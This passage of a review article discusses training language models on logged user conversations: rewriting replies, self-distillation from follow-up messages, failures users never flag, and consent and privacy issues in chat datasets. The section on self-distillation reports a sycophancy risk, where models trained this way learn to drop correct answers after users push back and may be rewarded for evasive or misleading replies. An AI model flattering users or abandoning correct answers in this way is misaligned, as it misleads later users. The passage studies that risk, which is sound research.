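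Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had Llama 3.1, the model they were training, rewrite replies itself. A model judge compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, considering each user's apparent preferences. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52% after. Ten people also preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

The complaints explain only part of this gain. When the researchers had the model write new replies without showing it the complaint, the win rate still reached 46.3%. On AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to individual users, the two versions were almost equal (35.2% with the complaints and 34.7% without). The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the logs with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on OpenAI's text, so the users had complained about different replies from the ones the model was correcting.

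Most of the improvement came from filtering rather than from the complaints. The method improved results by 18 to 23 points with a quality filter, but by only about 3 points without one. The filter used reward models to discard rewrites that were worse than the original and examples of low overall quality. If those reward models were trained on conventional preference data, as most are, the method still depends on raters' judgments.

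A clear advantage of logs is that they include more people than any project could easily hire as raters. Training on conversations from 1,268 users gave better results than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, having more users produced a better reward model.

Liu and colleagues compared labelling with rewriting on two older 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the new replies, and the models learned to imitate them. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions scored out of 10, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests and scores that can fall below zero. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

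| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaint labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies in random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies rewritten to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

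Rewriting gave the best results on the short questions, but on the detailed requests it did worse than collecting new replies from GPT-4o-mini, and with Vicuna it lowered the score. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a rewritten reply meets a wish the user had not yet expressed. If someone asks for an email and later asks for a formal tone, the model learns to write formally without being asked. This may help with vague requests but hurt with precise ones.

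Labelling errors may also have limited how well the methods worked. When Liu and colleagues tested their automatic detector on conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Learning from hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method, called self-distillation, that needs neither labels nor new replies. A model can usually give a better answer once the user has objected to the first one, so the method trains the model to respond as it would if given the objection in advance.

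For each reply in the log, the training program does the following:

1. It calculates how likely the model is to produce each word of the reply, given only the conversation up to that point.
2. It repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt, marked as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. It makes a word more likely if its probability rose in the second calculation, and less likely if it fell.

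The size of the adjustment depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, x is the conversation, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the token at position i, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the sequence of tokens before it. A token may be a word, part of a word, or punctuation.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. Suppose the model gave the comma a probability of 0.6 before seeing the objection and 0.1 after. A for the comma is then log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.8 to 0.9, its A is about 0.12, and training slightly encourages it. The model learns to stop after the first word, although nobody wrote a corrected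 reply. When the user's next message is unrelated to the reply, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback. Of the three tests, AlpacaEval uses a model to compare replies with those of a reference model, IFEval checks whether replies follow precise instructions, and the third consists of hard problems, mostly in mathematics and coding.

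| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, with preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Apart from the 8-point rise for the smallest model, the gains are small. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points means about six more correct replies, which could be chance. The consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single figure. The method also works fairly well with poor data. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, about half the gain from the selected ones, but lost 0.6 points on the hard problems.

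The log data puts the method at a disadvantage because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies. The model being trained re-evaluates another model's replies, and may never have made the same mistakes. The designers intended the method for a model's own replies, which a developer with a live service could use, but they tested this only with simulated users who had particular preferences, such as short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original. It also adapted quickly when the researchers reversed the user's preference partway through. But one model both played the user and judged the results, and simulated users tend to state their wishes more clearly than people do.

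Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method makes the user in the conversation more satisfied, so sycophancy is an obvious risk. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong and the model tends to give in, the model will assign the correct words a lower probability once it has seen the follow-up. Training then makes it less likely to give that answer to the next person who asks. The researchers warn that follow-ups can reward evasive or misleading replies, and that their method can't distinguish a harmless correction from an attempt at manipulation. Their main tests measured instruction-following, writing, coding, mathematics and knowledge, so they don't establish whether the trained models flattered users more.

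### Failures that draw no complaint

All three methods get little or no training signal when the user doesn't react. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 assessed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed, so a developer who caught every complaint would still find only 21% of the failures.

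The most common type was a conversation that ended abruptly after a poor reply. In others, the model misunderstood the user's question and neither of them mentioned it, or the user accepted a wrong answer because the model sounded certain.

The 79% figure overstates how often people stay silent while still talking to the model, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain within the log. Among longer conversations, about 50% of the failures were invisible, which is a better estimate. An abrupt ending is also ambiguous, because satisfied users leave without comment too.

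Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on which conversations had failed (kappa of 0.84) when both worked from the same short report of warning signs. When they judged the conversations directly, kappa was 0.62, so the labels are less certain than the first figure suggests.

Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single messages from WildChat, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user responded to the new answers.

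Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it breaks. Replies that missed the user's goal without anyone remarking on it were more typical of creative writing. Training on follow-ups should therefore correct a model's programming errors more reliably than its false claims about health or history. Like thumbs-up ratings, follow-ups labelled as praise can even reward mistakes that the user didn't notice. Someone in distress who finds a reply cold may close the chat, as psychiatrist B feared, leaving no follow-up to train on.

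### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users had to accept an agreement and then confirm in a separate box that their data "may be published or shared". Zheng and colleagues obtained consent through their website's terms of use, which visitors are less likely to have read. Clear consent also changes who takes part, because someone who wants to discuss a diagnosis or a failing marriage may well choose a chatbot that doesn't publish the conversation.

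Removing names only partly protects people's privacy. Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to delete names, phone numbers and similar details, replaced each IP address with a code, and released locations no more precise than a state. They consider it infeasible to trace a conversation to a person, but researchers can still use the codes to link conversations from the same address, as Zhu and colleagues did to follow people over time. One conversation might mention a user's job and another an illness, and together these details could identify the user even if neither would alone. People also write about their partners, friends and colleagues, who have not consented.

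Commercial developers have far larger logs, and OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some of them. By late 2025, both allowed training on chats from personal accounts unless the user switched it off, and excluded business customers by default. A default setting is weaker evidence of consent than WildChat's separate consent box, but it probably gives a broader sample because it includes people who never thought about the setting.

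Users who agree to share their data may not expect every use of it. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that supports people in crisis by text message, had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity said it had removed identifying details and had told users about data sharing in its terms. Critics replied that someone thinking about suicide is in no position to study terms of service. Within days, the charity stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

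The objection was that people had written to get help, and a company was using their words to improve a commercial product. The same objection would apply to a developer that trained a chatbot on its users' conversations about suicide, even if those users had left the default setting on. A developer that leaves those conversations out has to get its examples from clinicians, actors or simulated users.
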